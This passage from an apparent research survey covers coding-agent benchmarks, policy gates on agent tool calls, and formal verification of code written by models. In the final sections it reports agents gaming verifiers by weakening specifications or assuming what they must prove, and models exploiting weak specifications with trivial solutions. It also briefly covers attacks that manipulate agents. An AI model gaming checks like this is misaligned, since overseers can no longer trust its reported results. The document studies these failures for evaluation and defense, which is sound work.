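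Weak tests were almost as common a problem. Of the 166 issues that the agent failed to solve, 80 had a valid test. The developers' fix passed these tests, but so did the agent's wrong patch, and the agent stopped working once its test passed.

The researchers also gave a repair agent tests from four other systems, which they sorted by running them on deliberately flawed versions of the developers' fix. Tests that rejected most of the flawed versions raised the agent's repair rate from 67.3% to 75.8%. Valid tests that accepted many of them made no difference, and the rate stayed at 69.5%. Tests that rejected the developers' fix lowered the rate from 44.5% to 40.9%. Salesforce similarly found that a test that misses the fault can lead a model to repair the wrong thing.

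Writing the test before the patch should reduce the shared errors, because there is no patch yet to imitate. Xu and Wu cite research in which tests written after seeing an incorrect program detected fewer faults than independently written ones. CoHarden, the system proposed in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, does not let the agent edit the program until it has a test that reproduces the bug. The agent then writes a patch, and a model makes flawed copies of that patch. The agent keeps strengthening the test until the new version catches every flawed copy that the previous version would have caught.

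CoHarden raised the share of solved tasks from 61.4% to 69.4% with GPT-5-mini and from 70.8% to 78.7% with Claude Opus 4.5. Both parts were necessary, since with GPT-5-mini it solved only 62.4% without the test-first step and 61.0% without the strengthening. But because the same model interprets the report for both the test and the patch, an initial misreading can survive the strengthening.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

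Developers' tests have faults too. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults in their tests or description.

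| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| The tests demand implementation details that the issue doesn't mention ("narrow" tests) | 35.5% |
| The tests check features that the issue doesn't ask for ("wide" tests) | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

Narrow and wide tests are both too strict. For example, one narrow test checks a change to Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The issue was a request for Pyreverse to show the types a programmer has declared. The developers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name, even though that name isn't in the issue. A patch that fully meets the request but gives the function a different name crashes the tests before they check any diagram.

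One wide test checks a SymPy function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The developers fixed three issues in one pull request, so their tests cover all three. The benchmark gives the agent only one of the issues, and models often fixed it correctly but failed the tests for the others.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model kept failing. But it amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. Three experts had already reviewed every task to remove such faults.

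The audit also affects the interpretation of the TDFlow results. An agent that can see the developers' test knows that it must name its function `get_annotation`, but no one could have written a test requiring that name from the issue alone. Part of the difference between 94.3% and 68.0% therefore probably comes from information missing from the issue, as well as from skill at writing tests.

Agents sometimes passed these unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of Django. The tests are hidden from agents, but the projects and their fixes are public and may be in a model's training data. Given only the task's label, Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the fix for the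 username bug.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then reviewed the flagged tasks, and a team of engineers reviewed them separately. The agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all public tasks), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone who had audited the whole set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

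The second audit also counted weak tests, which barely checked the requested feature. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents' review did so in 4.1%. The true share may be higher because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and few attempts fail weak tests.

### What maintainers rejected

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined patches that had passed the tests to find out what the tests let through. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, took part from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 issues, without being told who or what had written each one.

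METR mixed in 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so even good patches often fail a second review. To adjust for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24.2 percentage points lower than their scores on the benchmark's tests, compared with 34.9 points lower without it. Roughly half the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so that gap may partly reflect one person's standards.

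The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed every test:

- The patch didn't solve the reported problem, or its solution had bugs.
- It solved the problem but broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

Better tests could catch most of the first two kinds, since both concern what the program does. The third, code quality, is different because two programs can behave identically when only one is easy to maintain. Projects automate some quality checks with linters, which compare code against style rules, but the maintainers in the study didn't have them. It is much harder to write a rule for whether a change fits a large project's design. Code quality also seems to matter more as agents improve. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable patches barely rose, but many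 patches that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality.

The study probably overstates how many patches a project would ultimately reject, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after criticism. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. But the study was lenient in one respect, as METR told the maintainers not to hold missing tests against a patch.

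METR also looked for correct patches that the tests had wrongly rejected, and found them for only 1 of 27 issues. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may reflect how the tasks were chosen. OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that a model kept failing, and METR's sample was small and not random. At least in METR's three projects, the tests passed patches that maintainers would reject far more often than they failed patches that maintainers would accept.

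## Company rules compiled into permission checks

SWE-bench runs its tests after the agent has finished, and a project can discard a patch that fails. But a shop may never recover a refund that its agent has paid out, so it needs to check the refund before the agent issues it. Such agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests such as `issue_refund(order=1182, amount=80)` that other software carries out. A gate between the agent and its tools can compare each call with rules compiled from the company's written policy.

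### Amazon's AgentCore Policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers such a gate in Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. The gate has been generally available since March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Two pages of documentation, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* and AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*, describe how a sentence becomes a rule:

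1. An administrator describes the rule in plain English.
2. A language model drafts candidate policies in Cedar, an open-source language for permission rules.
3. AgentCore validates the drafts against the tools' schema, which lists each tool with the name and type of every input. A rule about `amount` fails here if the refund tool has no such input.
4. Automated reasoning looks for policies that allow too much, allow too little or contain a condition that can never be true.
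5. Someone reviews the drafts and creates permanent policies from the ones they want. AWS deletes the drafts after seven days.
6. On every tool call that goes through AgentCore's gateway, the gate evaluates the policies and allows or denies the call.

AWS explains that Cedar denies a call unless at least one `permit` rule matches it, and that a matching `forbid` rule overrides every permit. The gate runs outside the agent's code and needs no language model to apply a Cedar rule, so it still enforces the refund limit if a customer talks the agent into requesting a refund above it. Administrators can also have the gate log its decisions for a while before it enforces them.

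The analysis in step 4 should flag a rule that requires an amount both under $50 and over $100, since no refund could satisfy it. It can't check whether $100 is the limit the company intended. *AutoCedar* (2026) tested the translation itself. When a model wrote Cedar policies directly, 66.0% of 200 were logically equivalent to a reference policy. A system that first derived a formal target from reviewed material, then returned each failed check to the model with any counterexample, reached 89.0%.

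### An invented refund rule

Suppose a shop's rule is "refund up to $100 within 30 days, unless the item was damaged". The word "unless" can be read in at least three ways, each with a different outcome for damaged items.

| Effect of damage | Condition for a refund | $80 on day 10 | $80 on day 45 | $150 on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts both limits | (amount ≤ 100 and days ≤ 30) or damaged | Allow | Allow | Allow |
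| Lifts only the time limit | amount ≤ 100 and (days ≤ 30 or damaged) | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Rules out a refund | amount ≤ 100 and days ≤ 30 and not damaged | Deny | Deny | Deny |

A shop that worries about goods breaking in the post probably means one of the top two, and a shop that worries about customers breaking things means the bottom one. All three conditions allow some refunds and deny others, so an analysis that looks for rules that always or never allow a call would accept any of them. In simplified Cedar, the most generous reading is:

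```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when {
  (context.input.amount <= 100 && context.input.days <= 30)
  || context.input.damaged
};
```

The rule needs three facts:

| Clause | Fact | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| "up to $100" | The amount | The tool call |
| "within 30 days" | Today's date and the date of purchase or delivery | A clock and the order records |
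| "unless the item was damaged" | The item's condition | No system records it |

If the refund tool takes only an order number and an amount, the schema check will reject `days` and `damaged`. The developer could add both as inputs, but then the agent would fill them in. Ordinary code can easily look up the order and count the days instead, but for `damaged` the agent has only the customer's word, perhaps with a photo. Even if the gate applies its rule correctly, anyone who types "it arrived broken" could get a refund of any size at any time.

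The shop can make the clause checkable by having an employee inspect returned items and record the result, or it can send every damage claim to a person. Either choice changes the policy, because customers with broken goods now have to wait. The shop could also let a second model judge the photo, but it would then lose the certainty that made a fixed rule attractive.

The rule would also allow three $90 refunds on the same order, since each would pass on its own. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls this a cumulative sum violation, one of several ways a series of permitted steps can break a policy. Cedar keeps no history of its own, but AgentCore now also accepts rules in Dogwood, a newer language that can refer to earlier events in the same session, for example to keep a running total under a budget. A customer who comes back the next day may start a new session, so the shop would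 still need to check the order's earlier refunds.

### ToolGuard and VeriGuard

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes how IBM's ToolGuard compiles policies into Python functions. These functions can read the conversation and call other tools to look up facts such as a delivery date. A model first matches passages of the policy to tools and writes examples of requests that comply with each rule or violate it. It sets aside rules that can't be checked with the available information, probably including the damage clause. ToolGuard then turns the examples into tests and has a model write the code, retrying until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts.

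The researchers tried this on the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. They wrote 61 separate tests by hand, 25 with permitted requests and 36 with forbidden ones. The best guards passed 82% on average when people had matched the policy to the tools, and 75% when a model had also done the matching. Errors were more common on permitted requests. The researchers attribute this to invented code that kept a guard from finishing, which blocks the call even when the policy allows it.

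In the full benchmark, ToolGuard raised the agent's success rate from 45.0% to 68.5% on 22 tasks. The share of tasks the agent solved in all ten attempts rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. But in all 22 tasks the customer wants something the policy forbids, so these gains don't measure how often the guards interfere with legitimate requests. ToolGuard is now a beta component of Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, where users can review and edit the generated code before turning it on.

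Google's *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof that the code enforcing a policy meets a formal contract. A model writes the code as a Python function and writes the contract separately. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It tests the function and then uses a program verifier, Nagini, to carry out the proof.

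The function and the contract can agree and both be wrong if they share the same misreading. Miculicich and colleagues say that the user has to validate the contract. Errors can also enter at run time, when another model reads the agent's data and fills in the function's inputs. That model could set `damaged` to true because the customer said so, and no proof about the function would reveal the problem.

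VeriGuard's tests were mostly about security, so its numbers aren't comparable with ToolGuard's:

- On Agent Security Bench, which tries to manipulate agents into harmful actions, attacks succeeded about half the time or more without a defense and never with VeriGuard. Simply asking a model whether each action was allowed also stopped every attack, but it usually interfered more with the agent's real work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 63.3% of their tasks under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the model's judgment.
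- On EICU-AC, which tests who may see which hospital records, VeriGuard made no errors.
- On Mind2Web-SC, which forbids certain users certain actions on websites, it caught 99–100% of the forbidden actions. Between 5% and 9% of the actions it blocked were permitted.

In a breakdown of the first test, generating, clarifying and testing the code had already stopped attacks from succeeding before the researchers added the formal proof. The proof may still matter for cases that the benchmark lacks.

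### Allowing one thing without forbidding the rest

A 2026 study used a solver at run time instead. In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) translated an airline's policy into SMT-LIB, the language Kiro uses for requirements. They began with fully automatic translation and found it too unreliable. Amazon's Automated Reasoning tool, a separate Bedrock feature that normally checks a model's statements against business rules, did better. It produced about 600 lines that covered some 95% of the policy, as judged by a model. But for cancellations it had written something like this:

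```
(=> booked_within_24_hours may_cancel)
```

This is a one-way implication, like Lahiri's specification for common elements. It allows a cancellation within 24 hours but doesn't forbid later ones, so the solver would let a customer cancel a flight booked last week. Policies rarely state the "only if" because people take it for granted. Cedar is safer here because it denies anything that no rule permits.

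Winston and colleagues repaired the translation by hand and tested it on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. With the solver, the share of the agent's data-changing calls that were invalid fell from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct calls, and its overall success rate barely changed. A model extracted the facts for the solver from the conversation, so the solver could have worked from wrong facts even if the rules were perfect.

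### Rules that defeat themselves

Newer systems try to keep the agent's claims out of the evidence. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) accepts facts only from real tool results and the customer's own messages. Its compiler uses a model to match each policy clause to conditions from a fixed list that people prepare in advance. Simple checks that don't use a solver then repair or reject faulty rules. They found structural faults in 29 of 79 draft rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop.

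One draft rule came from the instruction to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. It blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools needed to authenticate them, so no conversation could proceed. A check for rules that never allow anything could miss this error, because the rule does allow calls from authenticated customers. The compiler fixed the rule by exempting the two lookup tools.

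Some faulty rules look structurally sound. A phone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests when the bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule on recorded conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

For the main experiment on τ²-bench, they measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules:

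| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Of these, violations | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Violations if one "yes" may cover several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Tasks solved on a single attempt | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither change in single-attempt success is statistically significant. The two rows of violations differ because the policies require customers to confirm changes, and it is debatable whether agreeing to a list of changes confirms each one. Nearly half of the airline violations without a gate depend on how that question is answered.

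The gate also blocked permitted actions. The compiler turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule against every use of the tool that changes flights. That tool also handles cabin upgrades on the same flights, which the policy allows. The handwritten rules contained the same mistake and counted such upgrades as violations. Yu and colleagues discovered it only when they had another model review the refusals and then checked the disputed ones against the records.

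### Checks on actions and checks on results

"Never refund more than $100" is fairly easy to compile into a permission check because any violation happens in a particular tool call. The check can compare the refund amount with the limit and block the call if it is too high. "Do what the customer needs" is harder to compile because no single call settles whether the agent complied. The need may become clear only gradually in the conversation, several different actions might meet it, and the agent might fail by not acting at all. A list of prohibitions therefore can't be used to check whether the task was done, since blocking every call would enforce all of them.

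ToolGuard runs when the agent calls a tool, so it can't detect when an agent should have canceled a flight but didn't. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Permission checks also don't govern what the agent writes, so an agent can tell a customer that a refund is on its way without requesting one.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested how much a strict gate on tool calls hinders an agent. They wrote policies in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the gate decides each call exactly as the formal policy prescribes. A model drafted the rules from the τ²-bench policies, and people corrected them. The rules cover only the parts of those policies that a gate on tools can enforce. Without the gate, small Qwen models executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, and with it they executed none. When the gate explained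 its refusals, the share of tasks solved fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. When it refused without explaining, the share fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop.

The gate reduced success on legitimate tasks much more in a separate security test, where the agents had permission to read data but not to change it. Success on those tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, while the success rate of attacks through instructions in the user's own request fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. Attacks that only needed the agent to write something harmful in its reply still worked in 30.2% of the customer-service and travel cases, compared with 41.0% without the gate.

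Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a model translate an 88-rule policy for handling medical records into Cedar, added some technical rules, and replayed recorded agent runs against the result. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 94–100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They count a high rate as good because they were measuring how much of the policy the rules covered. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change. A live agent could have complied after a refusal, but a recorded run can't change, so the experiment doesn't show whether work could still get done under these rules.

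A check on results examines the final state after the agent has finished. τ²-bench, for example, compares the final database with the one its designers expected. Such a check can miss rules the agent broke along the way. In Yu and colleagues' retail experiment, 52 of the 239 successful runs without a gate contained a violation, often a second change made on a single confirmation. A check on results can also reward inaction. When Yu and colleagues switched the airline agent to Llama 3.3, the gate cut the agent's data changes from 1.65 to 0.11 per conversation, while the agent's success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. An agent that changes almost nothing can do well on these airline tasks because many of the requests should be refused.

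Checking results would be harder for a real shop than it is in the benchmark. The shop can verify that an $80 refund reached the customer's account, but it has no database of expected outcomes showing that this customer was owed $80. To establish that, it would again have to know whether the item arrived damaged.

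## Verified programs: a proof of the wrong specification

VeriGuard and LEANGUARD used proofs to check the small programs that guard an agent's actions. The same tools can check the programs an agent writes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, illustrate this with a Dafny method that finds the first position of a number in a list. A slightly shorter version is:

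```
method FindFirst(s: seq<int>, wanted: int) returns (p: nat)
  ensures p <= |s|
  ensures p < |s| ==> s[p] == wanted
  ensures forall q :: 0 <= q < p ==> s[q] != wanted
{
  p := 0;
  while p < |s| && s[p] != wanted
    invariant p <= |s|
    invariant forall q :: 0 <= q < p ==> s[q] != wanted
  { p := p + 1; }
}
```

The `ensures` lines are the specification. If the number is missing, the result is the length of the list. The `invariant` lines help with the proof by giving conditions that hold before the loop and after every pass through it. Dafny turns the method and these lines into logical statements and uses an SMT solver to look for a list that would violate one. If the solver proves there is none, the method meets its specification for lists of every length. Verus does the same for programs written in Rust. In Lean, the author writes out the proof and a small core program checks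 each step. But none of these tools can check whether the specification matches what somebody wanted. Without the third `ensures` line, Dafny would also accept a method that always reports the number as missing.

### Vericoding

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean having a model write both code and proof from a formal specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, with 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and to have the right value. The model gets no plain-language description. For most tasks, it had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages after each one.

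The main experiments used about 6,900 of the tasks and nine models.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Bursuc and colleagues think Lean was hardest because models mostly learn it from mathematics, and because a person writing Lean constantly sees the proof state, while the models saw it only five times.

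Giving models more feedback has since helped a great deal. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks with the model working as an agent that could search Lean's mathematics library. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of them with up to 50 model calls each. In 2025, all nine models together had solved between 13% and 44% of these tasks, depending on the source. Newer models did not explain most of the gain, because without reasoning and under the old procedure they scored about the same as their predecessors.

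Models have also become good at adding the proof hints to finished Dafny programs. The best result on one set of 782 programs was 68% in June 2024, and *AxDafny* (2026) reached 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models still had trouble with harder algorithms in early 2026. In *AlgoVeri* (2026), GPT-5.3 Codex solved 42.9% of tasks on classical algorithms in Dafny and 11.7% in Verus and in Lean. Models coped with sorting and simple data structures but struggled with graphs.

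These scores measure whether the code meets the specification it was given. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. If a weak specification allowed a trivial solution, the models tended to supply one. Adding the original description in words made no significant difference on one set of tasks, which is unsurprising because a model scores nothing for meeting a requirement that the formal specification lacks.

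### Testing a specification with contest hacks

Someone still has to write the specification, usually from a request in prose. *Verus-SpecGym* tests only this step, using 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming contest site. An agent reads a problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus. It doesn't write a program, so there is no proof for the verifier to check.

The benchmark instead runs each specification on cases with a known verdict. Verus specifications normally can't run any more than Dafny ones can, so the researchers extended a feature of Verus that turns them into ordinary Rust functions. Some cases are the contest's official tests. The others come from "hacks", inputs that contestants submit to break a rival's program after it has passed the official tests. The outcome of a hack shows how a correct specification should treat it:

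- If Codeforces rejects the input as invalid, the precondition should reject it too.
- If the input is valid and the rival's program answers correctly, the specification should accept both the input and the answer.
- If the input is valid and the program answers wrongly, the postcondition should reject the answer.

The wrong answers are therefore real programmers' mistakes, unlike Lee and Heo's shuffled outputs. The median task has 29 wrong answers and 12 invalid inputs. The agents saw only three sample cases, all of which a specification should accept, and could spend up to $2.50 and 75 minutes on each task.

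| Model | Specification accepted everything it should | It also rejected everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications that passed the valid examples also accepted an invalid input or a wrong answer, so testing with valid examples alone would have made the model look much better than it was. For instance, one problem asked for pairs of numbers with no common factor, and a specification accepted pairs that had one. The three lowest-ranked models often failed because their specifications didn't compile.

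Writing the specification was often harder than writing the program. In a set of 187 problems that GPT-5.3 Codex had specified wrongly, each with only one right answer per input, the model solved 153 in Python. It was also an unreliable judge of its own specifications. Of 191 that compiled but were wrong, it called 49 correct.

A precondition that allows too many inputs makes the whole specification too strict. For example, if the precondition for binary search doesn't require a sorted list, nobody can prove that a correct binary search meets the specification.

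| | Too weak | Too strict |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Leaves out inputs the program should handle | Includes inputs the program needn't handle |
| Postcondition | Permits wrong results | Forbids right results |

### Comparing accepted contracts with a reference

Wang and colleagues, in VerusEval, examined contracts that Verus had already accepted. They used somewhat older models (GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and two from DeepSeek) to write contracts and proofs for 762 Rust functions. With four different workflows, this produced 13,716 files. Verus accepted about half, and 7,081 of those were suitable for three further checks:

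1. Try to prove that the contract is vacuous, because its precondition excludes every input or its postcondition is always true.
2. Test the contract on right results, wrong results and invalid inputs.
3. Try to prove that the contract is equivalent to a reference contract.

The third check compares a contract with the reference in both directions. VerusEval calls the contract "sound" if it is not too weak and "complete" if it is not too strict.

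Only 42.3% of the accepted contracts passed all three checks, while 53.5% failed at least one and the rest were inconclusive. Few were outright vacuous (104 cases). The tests rejected 23.6% of the contracts, and of those that passed every test, only 63.2% were provably equivalent to the reference.

The 53.5% figure probably overstates the problem, because for 55% of the flagged contracts the only evidence was a failed proof, which doesn't show that two contracts differ. Counting only contracts with a concrete counterexample or a proof of vacuity lowers the figure to about 24%. Acceptance rates are still a poor way to compare systems. With Qwen3-Coder, Verus's acceptance rate was 20.6 percentage points higher for one workflow than for another, but the two workflows' contracts matched the references almost equally often.

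Sometimes the reference was wrong. The reference for a function that finds the smallest number in an array didn't require the result to come from the array. Five models wrote the 11 accepted contracts for that function, all of which included this requirement, so none matched the reference. After Wang and colleagues repaired the reference, 10 of the 11 matched. They reviewed 61 references that looked suspicious and found likely defects in 36, most often a missing guarantee.

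This reverses the usual arrangement, in which models are judged against the reference. It works because Verus had already proved that the program meets the stronger specification. But that specification may still be stricter than anyone wanted, and several models can make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues also compared the references with the programs, not with a description of what the programs were for, so their review wouldn't reveal a program that does the wrong thing.

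### Three ways a verified program can fail

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three properties that people tend to treat as one when they call a program "verified". The paper calls these properties "failure surfaces" because a system can fail at each one separately.

| Surface | Question | How they check it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Does the verifier accept the proof? | Run the verifier |
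| Binding | Does the proof concern the specification at all? | Look for a postcondition that mentions a definition from the specification |
| Fidelity | Does the specification capture the request? | Run the postcondition on right and wrong results, or the program on held-out tests |

A request to sort a list of numbers shows how the three come apart. A Dafny method without any `ensures` line passes the first check if it terminates and never reads outside the list, whatever it returns. It fails the second. Now suppose that somebody adds the obvious requirement, that the result is in order:

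```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

Dafny accepts this method, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. If the requirement had a name in a separate specification file, such as `Sorted(r)`, the method would pass the second check as well. It still throws away the user's data. More requirements help only gradually, as the input [3,1,3] shows:

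| The result must | A wrong result that still passes |
|---|---|
| be in order | [] |
| also be as long as the input | [0,0,0] |
| also contain the same values as the input | [1,1,3] |
| also contain each value as often as the input does | None, since only [1,3,3] is left |

In Dafny, the last requirement is `multiset(r) == multiset(a)`, which means that `r` has the same elements as `a`, each the same number of times. It makes the two requirements above it unnecessary. A person who reads "the result is in order" under a method called `Sort` could easily miss that this requirement is missing, because they already know that sorting keeps the elements.

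Vempaty and colleagues measured the gap between the first two surfaces by using Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a 2025 system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. On the HumanEval problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that mentioned a definition from the specification.

The model wasn't gaming the check, since the example in its prompt had no postcondition either. The example had only sample tests, which Dafny assumes will pass during the proof and checks only when the program runs. Most of the programs were also correct, with 92.6% of attempts passing HumanEval's ordinary tests, but the acceptance rate had very little to do with their correctness. The 1.9% figure also calls for some caution, because the binding check rejects a good postcondition written directly into the method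 and accepts a named one that is always true.

Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which builds the binding check into its loop. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs failed held-out tests. Weak specifications are the most likely explanation for many of these failures, but errors in the translation from Dafny or in the tests may have caused some.

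In the second set, 1,316 programs had been verified and had passed the held-out tests, but only 535 of them also passed a stricter evaluation of their specifications, which checks the precondition and runs the postcondition on right and wrong results. Most of these programs therefore seemed to work but had a specification that failed the evaluation. This matters when an agent edits the program, because a specification that is too weak will let the new version break things the old one got right.

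### Holding the specification fixed

An agent that only has to satisfy a verifier can also change what the verifier checks, either by weakening the specification or by adding as an assumption something it was supposed to prove. In *LiveFMBench*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications for C programs. Measured accuracy fell by about 20% once they excluded answers that deceived the prover or ignored the surrounding code. *AlgoVeri* reports similar behavior.

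The remedy is to compare what the agent submits with what it received. Bursuc and colleagues kept the specification out of the model's reach and searched the rest for known ways around the verifier. Ma and colleagues went further and made the comparison part of a model's training. Their audit extracts the specification from each submitted program and requires an exact match with the original. It also looks for instructions to skip a proof. The result of the audit outweighs the verifier's:

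| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, original specification | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof, altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Any proof that assumes what it should show | −2 or less |

A model that can't finish a proof therefore scores higher by submitting a partial proof than by changing the specification. After training with these scores, models produced verified code for 93.5% of the Dafny tasks not used in training, up from 66.1%.

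Requiring an exact match with the original specification also preserves its mistakes. If the original requires only that the list be in order, the method that returns an empty list passes. An agent that noticed the omission and added the `multiset` line would fail the audit, because the audit treats an added requirement as an alteration. The 11 contracts that improved on VerusEval's reference would also have failed. A system could let the agent report a suspected gap separately, but someone would then have to decide whether the agent is right.

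A second experiment in the same paper shows another limit. Each task pairs a bug report from SWE-bench Verified with a small Python program that models the behavior the fix requires, and the specification covers only that program, not the real project. After training, the models produced verified code for every held-out task. When the agent also had to submit a patch for the real project, the patch passed the project's own tests on 72.5% of the tasks, up from 59.6% before training. The training helped, and the proofs may have too.

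### 3DGen and the standards of the internet

Lahiri's best example of a complete path from prose to verified code is 3DGen, which produced parsers for 20 network formats. Parsers often read untrusted messages, and a mistake in one can let an attacker into the machine. Microsoft already had 3D, a small language for describing message formats, and EverParse, a tool that turns those descriptions into C code. EverParse guarantees that the code is memory-safe and accepts exactly the messages that fit the description. But writing descriptions is slow. Microsoft's experts spent 18 months on about 5,000 lines for the company's own networking software.

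Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *3DGen*, gave this work to agents built on GPT-4:

1. One agent reads the published standard and explains it to another, which has the 3D manual and writes a description.
2. The 3D compiler reports errors in syntax and types, and the agents correct them.
3. An SMT solver constructs messages that the description accepts and messages that it rejects. If there are two candidate descriptions, it can construct a message on which they differ.
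4. Wireshark, a widely used program for inspecting network traffic, determines whether each message is valid.
5. The agents revise the description until it agrees with Wireshark on every message, or until they run out of attempts.

The paper introduces the language with an option in TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. A computer uses this option to announce how much data it can take in one piece. According to the standard, the option consists of the number 2, the length 4 and then a two-byte number. In 3D, the part after the number 2 is:

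```
UINT8    Length;
UINT16BE MaxSegSize;
```

This description is too weak because nothing requires the length to be 4. EverParse would produce a verified parser that accepts a message with a length of 9. Writing `UINT8 Length { Length == 4 };` fixes this. The third and fourth steps can find such a gap, since the solver can generate a message with a length of 9, but only if Wireshark rejects that message.

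Fakhoury and colleagues mention a different mistake that would be harder to find this way. Somebody might leave out the letters `BE`, which mean that a number's most significant byte comes first. The value 1,460 is sent as the bytes 5 and 180, and a parser without the `BE` would read them as 46,085. Both versions accept the same messages, so comparing their verdicts with Wireshark's can't reveal the mistake.

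The results show how much depended on Wireshark. In 11 cases, 3DGen found rules in the standards that Wireshark doesn't enforce. Experts had written descriptions of seven of the formats by hand, and comparing these with the generated descriptions revealed errors in three of the handwritten ones. It also revealed two generated descriptions that agreed with Wireshark but lacked a required rule. Fakhoury and colleagues warn against using the system simply to copy an existing tool. A newer model would probably read the standards better than GPT-4 did, but it would get the same verdicts from Wireshark.

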